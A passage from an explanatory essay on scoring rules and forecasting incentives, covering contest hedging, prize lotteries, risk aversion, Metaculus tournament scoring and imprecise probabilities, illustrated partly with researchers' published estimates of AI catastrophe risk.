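If Joan says 51, she gives up nearly all her advantage in expected score, but she beats Peter whenever the more likely answer is right on at least 11 of the 20 questions. If she says 70, she needs at least 13 for a clear win. Monroe and colleagues compare this with sport, where leading teams slow the game down and trailing teams try long shots.

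Their proof covers a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and faces rivals who say 50. Moving halfway towards the rivals is better than staying close to the truth, so someone who believes 90 does better by saying 70 when there are at least 32 questions. But in long contests the favourite gains almost nothing by hedging. With 32 questions and one such rival, a forecaster who honestly says 90 would lose fewer than one contest in 1,000. Hedging helps more when the forecaster has a real lead that could easily be lost, as Joan does and MacKay did.

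Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants will be roughly honest if both think they can win and neither is sure what the other will report. They expect this to hold in contests with a moderate number of questions, such as geopolitical tournaments.

### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if it picks its winner by a fixed formula without any element of chance. They therefore propose a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With *n* entrants and the Brier score, each entrant's chance on a single question is

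1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (average loss of the other entrants − own loss)

Entrants can't affect each other's losses, so they can improve their chance of winning only by lowering their own expected loss, which means reporting honestly. In the ten-person contest, everyone still has a 10 per cent chance if all report honestly. The entrant who says 100 while the others say 60 now has a chance of 0.1 + 0.1 × (0.24 − 0.40), or 8.4 per cent.

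The drawback is that the best forecaster often loses. With *n* forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so even a perfect forecaster with nine hopeless rivals would win at most one time in five. Tom, who can read the weather charts, has an average loss of 0.09, while Ruth, who says 30 per cent every day, has an average loss of 0.21. In a contest between them, Tom would win only 56 per cent of the time. If the contest has many questions, the basic version of the lottery averages each forecaster's chances across them, so Tom's chance stays at 56 per cent however long the contest lasts.

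Witkowski and colleagues have a second version for such contests, which holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Over 100 days Tom would beat Ruth about 89 per cent of the time, and his chance approaches certainty as the number of days grows. If both were honest, comparing their total scores would pick Tom almost every time, so the lottery version is still somewhat less accurate in choosing the winner.

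The second version also requires the questions to be unrelated. If every question were a copy of the first, we would learn no more about the entrants from a hundred questions than from one. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) uses a weaker standard, which requires only that a forecaster's sensible reports stay within a set distance of their beliefs.

Neither version can use the log score, because its losses have no upper limit and an entrant's chance of winning can't fall below zero. An organiser may also find a lottery hard to promote. Witkowski and colleagues point out that a single large prize attracts attention, as Netflix found when it offered $1,000,000 for better film recommendations, and some of that appeal might fade if the best entry could lose the draw.

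### Forecasters who dislike risk

Paying every forecaster according to their score removes the race for first place, but it makes their attitudes to money matter. Suppose an employer pays £1,000 times (1 minus the Brier loss), and a forecaster believes an event has an 80 per cent chance. The forecaster values a sum of money by its square root, so each extra pound matters less than the one before.

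| Report | Pay if it happens | Pay if it doesn't | Average pay | Average square root of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.840 | 0.904 |
| 74 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.836 | 0.907 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.866 |

The best report is about 74. It costs the forecaster £3.60 on average but narrows the gap between the good and bad outcomes. For the same reason, someone who believes 20 would report 26, but someone who believes 50 would still report 50 because that pays the same whatever the outcome.

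Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that under all the usual proper rules, risk-averse forecasters report probabilities closer to 50 per cent than they believe, and that more risk-averse people move further towards 50. With three outcomes, the best report does not always lie between the forecaster's belief and an even split. In one of their examples, a forecaster who believes the probabilities are 30, 5 and 65 per cent does best by raising the 30 to nearly 35, which is more than the one third an even split would give.

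How much this matters depends on how people value money. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, finds that the distortion is small in many situations and often smallest under the log score. But Bickel cites a 1971 calculation by Murphy and Winkler in which a forecaster who believes an event is 90 per cent likely reports about 64 per cent under the quadratic rule.

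Cutting the payments doesn't necessarily reduce the shading. The square-root forecaster's best report is 74 whether the pay is in pounds or thousands of pounds. *Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010) shows that larger payments increase the shading for some risk-averse people and reduce it for others.

A forecaster's income may also depend on the event itself. An umbrella seller who forecasts rain earns more on wet days, so extra forecasting pay is worth more to them on dry ones. They can increase their dry-day pay by understating the chance of rain. If the square-root forecaster receives an extra £2,000 whenever the event happens, their best report when they believe the chance is 80 per cent drops from 74 to about 64 per cent.

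### An experiment with dice

Armantier and Treich tested these predictions in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, in June 2009. They recruited 301 current and former university students and split them into seven groups of at least 41. The exchange rate let them offer sums large enough for risk to matter.

Each person considered 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, with probabilities from 3 to 90 per cent. They picked one of 149 numbered options from a table instead of stating a probability. The table showed what each option paid if the event happened and if it didn't, based on the Brier score. At the end, the researchers drew one event at random, rolled the dice and paid everyone in cash. Because the researchers knew the true probabilities, they could measure the distortion directly, which isn't possible with forecasts of elections or wars.

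The control group could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. The other six groups each faced one change:

| Change | What happened to the reports |
|---|---|
| Payments ten times as large | Moved further towards 50 |
| The same large payments, but imaginary, with a flat fee | Closer to the true probabilities on average, but noisier |
| Bonus of 2,000 francs if the event happened | Lower for likely events |
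| Bonus of 8,000 francs if the event happened | Lower still for likely events |
| 2,000 francs to bet on the event, with a winning bet doubled | Lower for likely events |
| 2,000 francs to bet on the event, with a winning bet quadrupled | Lower still for likely events |

The control group overstated probabilities below about 50 per cent and understated those above it, as expected if people are risk-averse. Higher payments, of up to $88 (slightly more than a new graduate's average monthly salary), made the forecasts less accurate. People who could bet tended to bet heavily on likely events and lower their forecasts of them, so that the payment for the forecast would offset their losses if the event didn't happen.

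Bonuses and bets mostly shifted people's reports in the predicted direction, but by less than predicted. In theory, for instance, people offered the larger bonus should understate every probability, but their reports for the least likely events were much like the control group's.

Risk aversion can't explain all the shading either. Some of it remained when the payments were imaginary. It was also stronger when the probabilities were harder to work out. People shaded less for a 25 per cent chance that a number drawn from 1 to 100 would be 25 or less than for a 25 per cent chance that two dice would add up to between 2 and 6. Armantier and Treich suggest that people treated the harder cases as ambiguous. Some may have been unsure of their arithmetic, since only about half had taken a course in probability or statistics.

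Paying forecasters in lottery tickets for a fixed prize should remove the effect of risk aversion, because everyone prefers a higher chance of the same prize. The lotteries of Witkowski and colleagues have this advantage too. Armantier and Treich note doubts about how well the method works in practice. The method corrects for outside stakes only if they also pay out in tickets, which the umbrella seller's income does not.

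### How Metaculus pays its forecasters

Metaculus divides tournament prize money among forecasters rather than awarding a single prize or holding a lottery. According to its *Scores FAQ*, it uses a "Peer score", which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. Higher is better, and the scores on each question add up to zero. If one person says 80 per cent and everyone else says 60, that person gains 29 points if the event happens and loses 69 if it doesn't. Metaculus averages the score over the time the question is open and adds up the results across the tournament. It ranks forecasters by their totals and gives each one with a positive total a share of the prize money proportional to the square of that total.

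Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* illustrates this with a $1,000 prize pool and five forecasters. Three have positive totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 points, and win $762, $190 and $48. The other two win nothing. Under the system that Metaculus replaced in March 2024, one person sometimes won more than 90 per cent of the money. Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* recalculated the prizes for past tournaments and found that the new formula would have cut the winner's average share from 41 to 21 per cent and raised the top ten's share from 61 to 73 per cent. Metaculus rejected prizes directly proportional to total points because they would have spread the money too thinly to reward the best forecasters.

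Squaring the total brings back some of the incentive to exaggerate, because a large total earns disproportionately more. In the ten-person contest with one question, the formula works just like a single prize. The entrant who says 100 while the others say 60 is the only one with a positive score if the answer is yes, and takes the whole pool. (Metaculus caps forecasts at 99.9 per cent, but that changes nothing here.)

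With many questions the pull is much weaker. Suppose a forecaster expects 1,000 points from the rest of a tournament, and on one more question believes 80 per cent when everyone else says 60. If we ignore any effect on the other entrants' totals, the best odds to report are the honest odds multiplied by

(forecaster's total if the event happens) / (forecaster's total if it doesn't)

The ratio here is about 1.12, which turns honest odds of 4 to 1 (80 per cent) into about 4.5 to 1 (82 per cent). If the forecaster expects 5,000 points from the other questions, the best report is 80.3 per cent. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, and this calculation supports that description. Metaculus also gives less weight to questions that are closely related.

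Risk aversion has the opposite effect. The square-root forecaster from the earlier example would value a prize in proportion to the total, because the square root undoes the squaring. The two effects cancel for that person, so the best report is exactly 80. Less risk-averse people still have a slight reason to exaggerate, and more risk-averse people have a slight reason to hedge.

Incentives to gamble or play safe remain stronger near the cut-offs. Tournaments that end after 1 June 2025 pay no prize below $50, so a forecaster on course for $45 has little to lose by gambling, while one on course for $55 has a reason to play safe. Metaculus also publishes the rankings. A forecaster who cares more about finishing first than about the money is in much the same position as the mathematicians in York, and can check the rankings when revising forecasts in the last weeks.

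## A probability of AI catastrophe given as 10 to 90 per cent

In 2023, an interviewer guessed that the probability of an AI catastrophe was more than 10 per cent and less than 90. Jan Leike, who has co-led AI safety research at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, replied, "That's probably the range I would give too." *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, quotes the exchange alongside other researchers' estimates.

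The wedding guest gave the same range, 10 to 90 per cent, for the couple's marriage. Leike's range may likewise be an imprecise probability that doesn't stand for any single figure. The interviewer admitted that he hadn't spent much time looking for a single figure.

### What the range might mean

Other researchers have been just as vague. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the probability of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", adding that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Some researchers give only a minimum. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, put his probability above 80 per cent in 2023.

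The answer also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. In 2023, Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI models from human feedback, put the probability that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI at 20 per cent, and the probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that time at 46 per cent. Leike's range, as quoted, has neither a definition of catastrophe nor a deadline, and nobody could score it without both.

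*If Anyone Builds It* objects to giving a single probability of catastrophe and prefers several, each assuming a different response from society. A wide range can be shorthand for such a list. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 10 per cent if governments agree to strict controls and 90 per cent if they don't. If they also think an agreement has a 25 per cent chance, their overall probability is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 90 = 70 per cent. They have a single probability, but a range of 10 to 90 per cent leaves out how likely they think an agreement is. The range is a true imprecise probability only if they can't say how likely an agreement is.

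These estimates reached a far larger audience in September 2026. In a post viewed more than 110 million times, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that 10 per cent can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology" inside a laboratory. The public took it as they would a warning from an aircraft maker's head of safety that the odds of disaster were one in ten.

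If Axios is right, some of the exact-looking figures in this debate are imprecise probabilities too. Someone might say "10 per cent" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but a scorer would treat it as a fairly confident forecast that humanity will survive.

### Ranges as prices

We can give an imprecise probability a definite meaning by treating it as a buying price and a selling price. Imagine a ticket that pays £1 if the couple are still married in thirty years. Someone who puts the probability at 70 per cent should be willing to buy the ticket for anything under 70p and sell it for anything over 70p. The wedding guest would buy at 10p or less, sell at 90p or more, and refuse to trade in between. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, credit this approach to C. A. B. Smith.

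Refusing to trade can be reasonable when the evidence is thin. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, describe an urn with ten balls, where you know that three are red but don't know the colours of the other seven. The chance of drawing a red ball is then between 30 and 100 per cent, and you have no evidence favouring one figure in that range over another. They also imagine finding a coin outside a factory that makes only two kinds of trick coin, one landing heads 25 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent. Your probabilities for heads might then be those two figures, with nothing in between.

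Asking people to post prices does not reliably reveal their beliefs, though. In their 2025 paper *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues consider someone who has to post a price and then trade with an expert who already knows the outcome. If the same price applies to buying and selling, the expert always takes the winning side, so the person loses the gap between the price and the outcome on each ticket. This loss is the absolute error again, so someone who thinks the probability is 60 per cent does best to post a price of £1.

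If the rules allow separate buying and selling prices, the same person can offer to buy at £0 and sell at £1, and can't lose. People facing the expert therefore have a reason to make a firm call if they must name one price, but to give the widest possible range if they can name two.

### Trying the Brier score

No one could score a forecast of human extinction if it came true, so the wedding guest's forecast is an easier example. The Brier score needs a single number, and there are several ways to get one from a range. The table shows the resulting loss for the guest's range, a range of 0 to 100 per cent, and a forecast of 50 per cent. All three are centred on 50 per cent, so each forecast's loss is the same whether or not the marriage lasts.

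| Method | 10 to 90 | 0 to 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the number closest to the outcome | 0.01 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Score the number furthest from the outcome | 0.81 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Average the losses of the two ends | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Score the midpoint | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Score the closest number, then add the width | 0.81 | 1 | 0.25 |

Scoring a range by whichever of its numbers is closest to the outcome gives forecasters far too much credit. The guest is scored as having said 90 per cent if the marriage lasts and 10 per cent if it fails. Anyone can get a perfect score by saying "0 to 100 per cent" about everything. The band score for fixed lists has the same weakness when forecasters choose their own bands.

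Scoring the number furthest from the outcome is too harsh, because any single number inside the range does better whatever happens. Averaging the losses at the two ends also penalises the range, so the guest would do better to say 50. That average always equals the midpoint's loss plus the square of half the width, which here is 0.25 + 0.4² = 0.41. Scoring the midpoint gives the guest no reason to lie, but no reason to reveal the range either, since "10 to 90", "40 to 60" and "50" all receive the same score.

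The last method copies the interval score by penalising width. Seidenfeld and colleagues use this combination to show how such a penalty can go wrong. A forecast of 25 to 75 per cent loses 0.56, while a forecast of 50 per cent loses only 0.25.

A smaller penalty for width doesn't solve the problem. If the rule adds only a tenth of the width to the loss, someone who is sure that the probability is exactly 50 per cent expects a loss of 0.25 from saying so, but only 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.09 from saying "10 to 90", and no other report does better. Someone sure that it is exactly 70 per cent does best to say "17 to 93". The best width therefore depends on the size of the penalty, even for people with no doubt about the probability. If the penalty is at least half the width, then for any range there is a single number that does at least as well, whether or not the catastrophe happens.

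Penalising width works for the kitchen builder's range because the outcome can fall inside or outside it. A yes-or-no outcome counts as either 0 or 100 per cent, so it always falls outside a range of 10 to 90 per cent.

### Why no scoring rule works

Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no continuous rule that scores each forecast with a single number can be strictly proper for ranges, so another formula of this kind can't fix these failures. They published a journal version of the result in 2012.

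The Brier score shows why. It gives a forecast of 50 per cent a loss of 0.25 whether or not the marriage lasts. Suppose a rule uses the Brier score for single numbers and also gives "10 to 90" a fixed loss, whatever the outcome. If that loss is below 0.25, someone who believes exactly 50 per cent can improve their score by pretending to have the range. If it is 0.25 or more, the guest has no reason to admit to being vague, because saying 50 does at least as well.

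Making the range's loss depend on the outcome doesn't help. Suppose the range loses 0.1 if the marriage lasts and 0.4 if it fails. Someone who believes 65 per cent then expects to lose 0.21 by giving the range and 0.23 by saying 65. If we raise the 0.4 to 0.5 to stop this, the guest can say 70 instead, which loses 0.09 if the marriage lasts and 0.49 if it fails. Whatever pair of losses we choose, either some single number does at least as well in both cases, or someone with a precise belief expects to lose less by giving the range than by stating that belief.

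In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) reach the same conclusion by starting with a forecaster who knows nothing and whose honest report is "0 to 100 per cent". They count a rule as proper only if the honest report does at least as well as any other according to every probability in the forecaster's range.

1. The ignorant forecaster's range includes 0 and 100 per cent, so the honest report must do at least as well as any other if the event happens, and also if it doesn't.
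2. Everyone else can therefore say "0 to 100" too, and will never get a worse score than they would have got by being honest.
3. Someone who believes exactly 70 per cent must also do at least as well by saying 70 as by saying "0 to 100".
4. The two reports must therefore have the same expected score for that person, so the rule can't be strictly proper.

Singh and colleagues go on to argue that even a merely proper rule must give every report the same score for a given outcome, though that score can vary between outcomes. The only exception is that the rule could still punish someone who says exactly 0 or 100 per cent and turns out to be wrong.

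Both proofs assume that the rule scores ranges and single numbers on the same scale, using only the report and the outcome. Seidenfeld and colleagues also assume that a small change in a report changes its score only slightly. They allow various attitudes to risk, as long as a forecaster with a single probability minimises expected loss and no forecaster rules out a report that does at least as well as a rival report whatever happens.

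Singh and colleagues don't need to assume that small changes have small effects, but they use a stricter test of honesty. The guest must prefer "10 to 90" whether judging by a probability of 10 per cent or by one of 90 per cent, although the best forecasts under those two probabilities are very different. Critics could reasonably call this too demanding. But the dilemma with the Brier score doesn't depend on this test, because a forecaster of any temperament has no reason to prefer a range when a single number does at least as well whatever happens.

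### Two scores instead of one

Seidenfeld and colleagues offer a way out themselves, which is to score the two ends of the range separately. If *x* is the lower end and *y* the upper, the losses are:

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end | (1 − *x*)² | 1 + *x*² |
| Upper end | 1 + (1 − *y*)² | *y*² |

Each is a Brier score with an extra loss of 1 for one of the outcomes. A forecaster who guards against the worst case judges each possible report by the highest expected loss it would have under any probability in their range. For the lower end, the extra loss applies if the event doesn't happen, so the lowest probability gives the highest expected loss. The guest therefore chooses *x* as if the probability were 10 per cent, and does best to report 10. By the same reasoning, the guest reports 90 for the upper end.

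Adding the two losses together would reward the guest for misreporting the range. The honest range would lose 1.82 in total whatever happened, while reporting 50 for both ends would lose only 1.5. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore rank reports by the loss on one end and use the loss on the other only to break ties.

This rule is strictly proper for people who guard against the worst case, but it would make a strange contest because a tiny advantage on the lower end would outweigh any disadvantage on the upper end. It also works only for those people, since someone willing to weight the probabilities in the range would report the weighted average as both ends.

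In their 2025 paper, Schervish and colleagues try another approach, using an ordinary scoring rule to work out which single numbers the forecaster would be willing to report. Under one standard, a number is acceptable if it is the best report for some probability in the forecaster's set, so the acceptable numbers are exactly that set. For the coin from the trick factory, they would be 25 and 75 per cent. A more permissive standard rejects a number only if some other number is better according to every probability in the set. It would also accept everything between 25 and 75 per cent.

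The method can therefore recover a set of probabilities from someone who answers candidly. But the scoring rule scores only one number at a time, so a guest would lose nothing by naming 50 and leaving out the rest.

### Does accuracy require a single best belief?

The theorem matters to philosophers because some of them judge beliefs by how close they are to the truth, as forecasters judge forecasts. James Joyce, a leading defender of this view, also argues that thin evidence calls for imprecise beliefs. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that he can't hold both views along with all his other assumptions.

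They drop an assumption they call strict immodesty, which requires a rational person to regard only their own belief as rational. They doubt that rationality is so demanding. Under this assumption, if one person's probability of rain is 90 per cent and another's is 90.1, each would have to call the other irrational. Ranges have the same problem, because someone with a range of 85 to 95 per cent would have to call someone with a range of 84.99 to 95 irrational.

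Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler keep a milder requirement, that rational people shouldn't regard their own beliefs as irrational. Joyce would instead give up the assumption that a single number can measure inaccuracy. Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb, who also work on accuracy, would rather reject imprecise beliefs, as they told Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler.

The milder requirement may be enough for judging whether a belief is reasonable, but it is less useful for finding out what someone believes. Under a rule that scored midpoints, the guest could regard "10 to 90" as a perfectly good report and 50 as equally good, so a guest who disliked sounding vague would say 50.

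### Rules that depend on the user

Others have given up on finding one rule for everybody. Singh and colleagues describe a family of rules by the philosopher Jason Konek, who thinks there is no universal rule because of something inherent in imprecision. His rules use the Hurwicz criterion, which gives some weight to the best expected result in a range and the rest to the worst. Someone who mainly wants to avoid error would put more weight on the worst result, while someone who mainly wants to get at the truth would put more on the best.

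Christian Fröhlich and Robert Williamson, in 2024 work that Singh and colleagues also discuss, study imprecision that comes from models of data. A forecaster might, for instance, have records from several weather stations and no reason to trust one over the others. Fröhlich and Williamson assume that whoever uses the forecast prepares for the worst case. Their rule is proper but not strictly proper. They find that good scores and good calibration go together for single probabilities but not always for ranges.

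Singh and colleagues make the person who will use the forecast part of the scoring rule. Suppose the bride's parents want the wedding guest's opinion before deciding whether to put a house in both names. They can pay the guest a share of whatever they gain from the decision, as Savage suggested for the oil geologist. To decide, they first have to turn the guest's range into a single probability, and they tell the guest how they will do it.

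Announcing one fixed method isn't enough. If the parents say they will use the midpoint, "10 to 90" and "50" lead to the same decision and the same pay. Singh and colleagues show that this kind of problem arises for any announced method that never overrules a choice on which every probability in the range agrees. They apply the same result to Konek's rules.

Their solution is to choose the method at random after hearing the forecast. For example, the parents could draw a weight for the top end of the range, with every weight from 0 to 1 equally likely. If they draw ¼, the guest's range becomes ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 90 = 30 per cent. The guest knows how the draw works but not which weight will come up.

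Singh and colleagues assume that the guest judges each possible payment using the weight the parents drew. If the draw turns the range into 30 per cent, the guest judges the payment for that draw as if the true probability were 30 per cent. The honest range then gives the ideal number on every draw, while any other range gives the wrong number on most draws. If the Brier score stands in for the parents' gains and losses, the guest's average expected loss is 0.197 for saying "10 to 90", 0.200 for "0 to 100" and 0.250 for 50.

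The rule is strictly proper on this assumption, but the result depends heavily on it. Averaged over the parents' draws, the Brier loss for "10 to 90" is 0.30 whether the marriage lasts or fails, while the loss for "50" is always 0.25. The guest prefers the honest range only because they change their opinion of the marriage to match the weight drawn. A guest who guarded against the worst case without changing their opinion in this way would say 50. The random draw is therefore not enough to avoid the original dilemma, because the guest also has to adopt the parents' way of resolving the uncertainty.

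### Which single number to report

If a contest accepts only single numbers, a forecaster with a range has to choose one. The scoring rule can't determine which, because the best number depends on how the forecaster deals with the uncertainty.

Someone who can say how likely each probability in the range is to be right should report the weighted average, as the rain forecaster torn between 85 and 95 per cent should. For a range of 10 to 90, that average is not always 50. It is 50 with equal weight on 10 and 90, but about 37 with two thirds of the weight on 10 and one third on 90.

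"Equal weights" can also mean different things. Spreading the weight evenly over Legg's range of 5 to 50 per cent gives an average of 27.5 per cent, while spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the odds gives about 22 per cent. The gap is large compared with many disagreements about AI risk, and nothing in Legg's answer favours either method.

Someone who can't or won't assign weights can guard against the worst case. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster reports *q*, the expected Brier loss is

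*q*² + *p*(1 − 2*q*)

At *q* = 0.5 the second part is zero, so the loss is 0.25 for every *p*. If the guest says 40 per cent, the highest possible loss is 0.34, which occurs if the true probability is 90 per cent. The highest possible loss is the same if the guest says 60 per cent and the true probability is 10 per cent. Saying 50 per cent therefore gives the lowest worst-case loss.

If the whole range lies below 50, the formula is largest at the top of the range, so the best report is the top, and if the whole range lies above 50, the best report is the bottom. Schervish and colleagues prove the general rule, which under the Brier score is to report the number in the range closest to 50. The next table applies this rule to several public estimates, with "over 80" taken as 80 to 100 and "over 10" as 10 to 100.

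| Estimate (per cent) | Average, with weight spread evenly | Guarding against the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Leike: 10 to 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Legg: 5 to 50 | 27.5 | 50 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, as reported in 2026: 10 to 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Hendrycks: over 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Hubinger: over 10 | 55 | 50 |

Hubinger almost certainly didn't mean to suggest 50 or 55 per cent. People who say "over 10" usually mean a figure not far above 10, or only that the risk is too high to accept. The literal reading shows that a scorer can learn little from a minimum unless the forecaster also gives a maximum.

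Guarding against the worst-case score resembles hedging because it pulls forecasts towards 50 per cent, but the guest isn't hiding a firmer belief. When the whole range is below 50 per cent, it is also a reason to report the high end, but only because of the forecaster's score and not because of the harm a catastrophe would cause.

The result also depends on the scoring rule. Schervish and colleagues describe another strictly proper rule, with a loss of 1 − 3*q*² + 2*q*³ if the event happens and 2*q*³ if it doesn't. The two losses are equal at about 57.7 per cent, so someone with a range of 10 to 90 who guards against the worst case should report 57.7 instead of 50. The weighted average, by contrast, is the best report under every strictly proper rule.

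Some people weigh the best expected score as well as the worst, as the Hurwicz criterion does. Under that criterion, someone with a range of 10 to 90 per cent should still say 50 if they give the worst expected score at least half the weight. If they give it a quarter of the weight, they should say 30 or 70, which are equally good. If they consider only the best expected score, they should say 10 or 90. Someone with a very wide range can therefore sensibly make a fairly firm forecast if they are optimistic enough about their score.

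A reader can also convert the range to a single probability without asking the forecaster. *The effectiveness of imprecise probability forecasts* (1993) tested single probabilities calculated from people's ranges. One method, minimum cross-entropy, picks the probability in the range closest to a starting estimate. If that estimate is 50 per cent, the method gives the same answer as minimising the worst possible Brier loss.

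### Reporting belief, plausibility and ignorance

Converting a range to one number hides how unsure the forecaster was. In May 2026, Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, proposed reporting three quantities instead: belief, plausibility and ignorance.

The terms come from a theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Belief is the share of the probability assigned to the event based on the evidence. Plausibility is 1 minus the share assigned to the event not happening. Ignorance is plausibility minus belief, which is the share assigned to neither outcome.

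Suppose a bartender tells the wedding guest that the marriage will last. The guest thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the bartender knows the couple well and is certain to be right. Otherwise, the remark is no evidence either way. The guest's belief that the marriage will last is then 0.1. No evidence counts against it, so its plausibility is 1 and the guest's ignorance is 0.9. With an ordinary probability, the guest would have to divide that 0.9 between the two outcomes.

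The extra figures can distinguish people who would otherwise all say 25 per cent. Each person's single number in this table comes from splitting their ignorance equally between the two outcomes.

| Belief | Plausibility | Ignorance | Single number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 25 per cent |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 25 per cent |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25 per cent |

The person in the top row might be forecasting a well-tested trick coin. The person in the bottom row has evidence that the event is at most 50 per cent likely, and no evidence for the event. A reader deciding whether to pay for more research would want to know which of them made the forecast, even though their single numbers would get the same Brier score.

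For a yes-or-no event, belief and plausibility are the bottom and top of a range, and ignorance is its width. A belief of 0.1, a plausibility of 0.9 and an ignorance of 0.8 mean the same thing as "10 to 90 per cent". The impossibility theorem therefore applies to these reports as well, so they are no easier to score than a range.

A scorer could apply the Brier score to the single number and publish the forecaster's stated ignorance beside it without scoring it. Forecasters would still have the usual incentive to report the single number honestly, but they could exaggerate or understate their ignorance without penalty. The two-part rule from Seidenfeld and colleagues could score belief and plausibility separately, if forecasters guard against the worst case.

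With many events, a scorer could also check whether the ranges were consistent with what happened. If the guest gave "10 to 90" for each of 100 marriages, between 10 and 90 of them should last, allowing for chance. This test is easy to pass, and "0 to 100" can never fail it. The scorer would therefore also have to compare widths and prefer the narrower ranges among forecasters who pass, much as Gneiting and colleagues prefer the sharpest of the calibrated forecasts.

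Seidenfeld and colleagues use a similar safeguard when they judge whether a set of ranges is coherent. They count a rival set as better only if it scores better whatever happens and is at least as precise. This stops "0 to 100" from beating everything else, but it leaves many pairs of forecasts unranked, including those where the vaguer one scores better.

These checks would be of little use for evaluating Leike's range, even if it came with a definition of catastrophe and a deadline, because it concerns a single event. Whether or not the catastrophe happens, the outcome will be consistent with every probability between 10 and 90 per cent.

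## A forecaster who never goes below 1 per cent

One forecaster might put the risk of extinction from AI at 1 per cent and another at one in a million. A single outcome can't test either probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) think the forecasters' records on other questions can't show whom to trust either, because ordinary scores barely register a habit of overstating rare risks.

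Under the Brier score, saying 1 per cent when the true probability is one in a million carries no greater expected penalty than saying 51 per cent when the true probability is 50 per cent. A forecaster who overstates every remote danger but is slightly better at predicting elections can therefore easily outscore a rival who judges remote dangers accurately but is slightly worse at predicting elections.

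### F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always knows the true probability and reports it. G knows it too but reports 1 per cent whenever it is lower, whether it is 0.3 per cent or one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor say each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95 per cent chance of scoring better.

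They give the reasoning in a footnote:

1. F and G differ only on questions with a true probability below 1 per cent, which make up 1 per cent of the total.
2. On those questions, F's expected advantage is of the order of 0.01 under the log score and 0.01² under the Brier score.
3. Averaged over all the questions, the advantage is of the order of 0.01² and 0.01³.
4. Scores vary from question to question with a variance of about 0.1, so an average over *N* questions typically strays from its expected value by √(0.1/*N*).
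5. This random variation has to be much smaller than F's advantage, so *N* must be of the order of 1/0.01⁴ (a hundred million) or 1/0.01⁶ (a trillion).

"Of the order of" leaves out constants such as a half or a quarter. The figures from here on are a fresh calculation, not Narayanan and Kapoor's. With the constants restored, F's average advantage is 0.000025 under the log score and 0.00000033 under the Brier score, and the variances are 0.25 and 0.039. The number of forecasts each person needs is

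1.645² × 2 × variance / advantage²

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that gives a 95 per cent chance on one side of a bell curve, and the 2 is there because both forecasters' scores vary. The formula gives about 2 billion forecasts for the log score and 2 trillion for the Brier score. If F and G answer different questions, then, the essay's estimate for the log score is about twenty times too low.

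### When both answer the same questions

These numbers are so large mainly because F and G answered different questions. Most of the variation in their scores comes from one of them getting easier questions or having better luck with the 70 per cent forecasts, not from the floor.

People who compare forecasters usually try to avoid this. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, so we can only compare forecasters with each other. Metaculus's Peer score makes this comparison question by question.

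If F and G answer the same questions, they give identical forecasts on 99 per cent of them, so their scores on those questions are the same. Their total scores can differ only because of the questions where F goes below 1 per cent. Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.5 per cent, so F says 0.5 per cent and G says 1 per cent.

| | F's advantage, log score | F's advantage, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
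| Event doesn't happen | 0.0050 | 0.000075 |
| Event happens | −0.69 | −0.0099 |
| Expected | 0.0015 | 0.000025 |

F nearly always gains a little and occasionally loses much more. To find how many questions F needs, we average the advantage and its variance over every true probability from 0 to 1, counting the advantage as zero above the floor. Writing ε for the floor of 0.01, and dropping terms that change the answer by less than 1 per cent, we get:

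| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Average advantage per question | ε²/4 | ε³/3 |
| Variance of the advantage | ε²/4 | ε⁴/3 |
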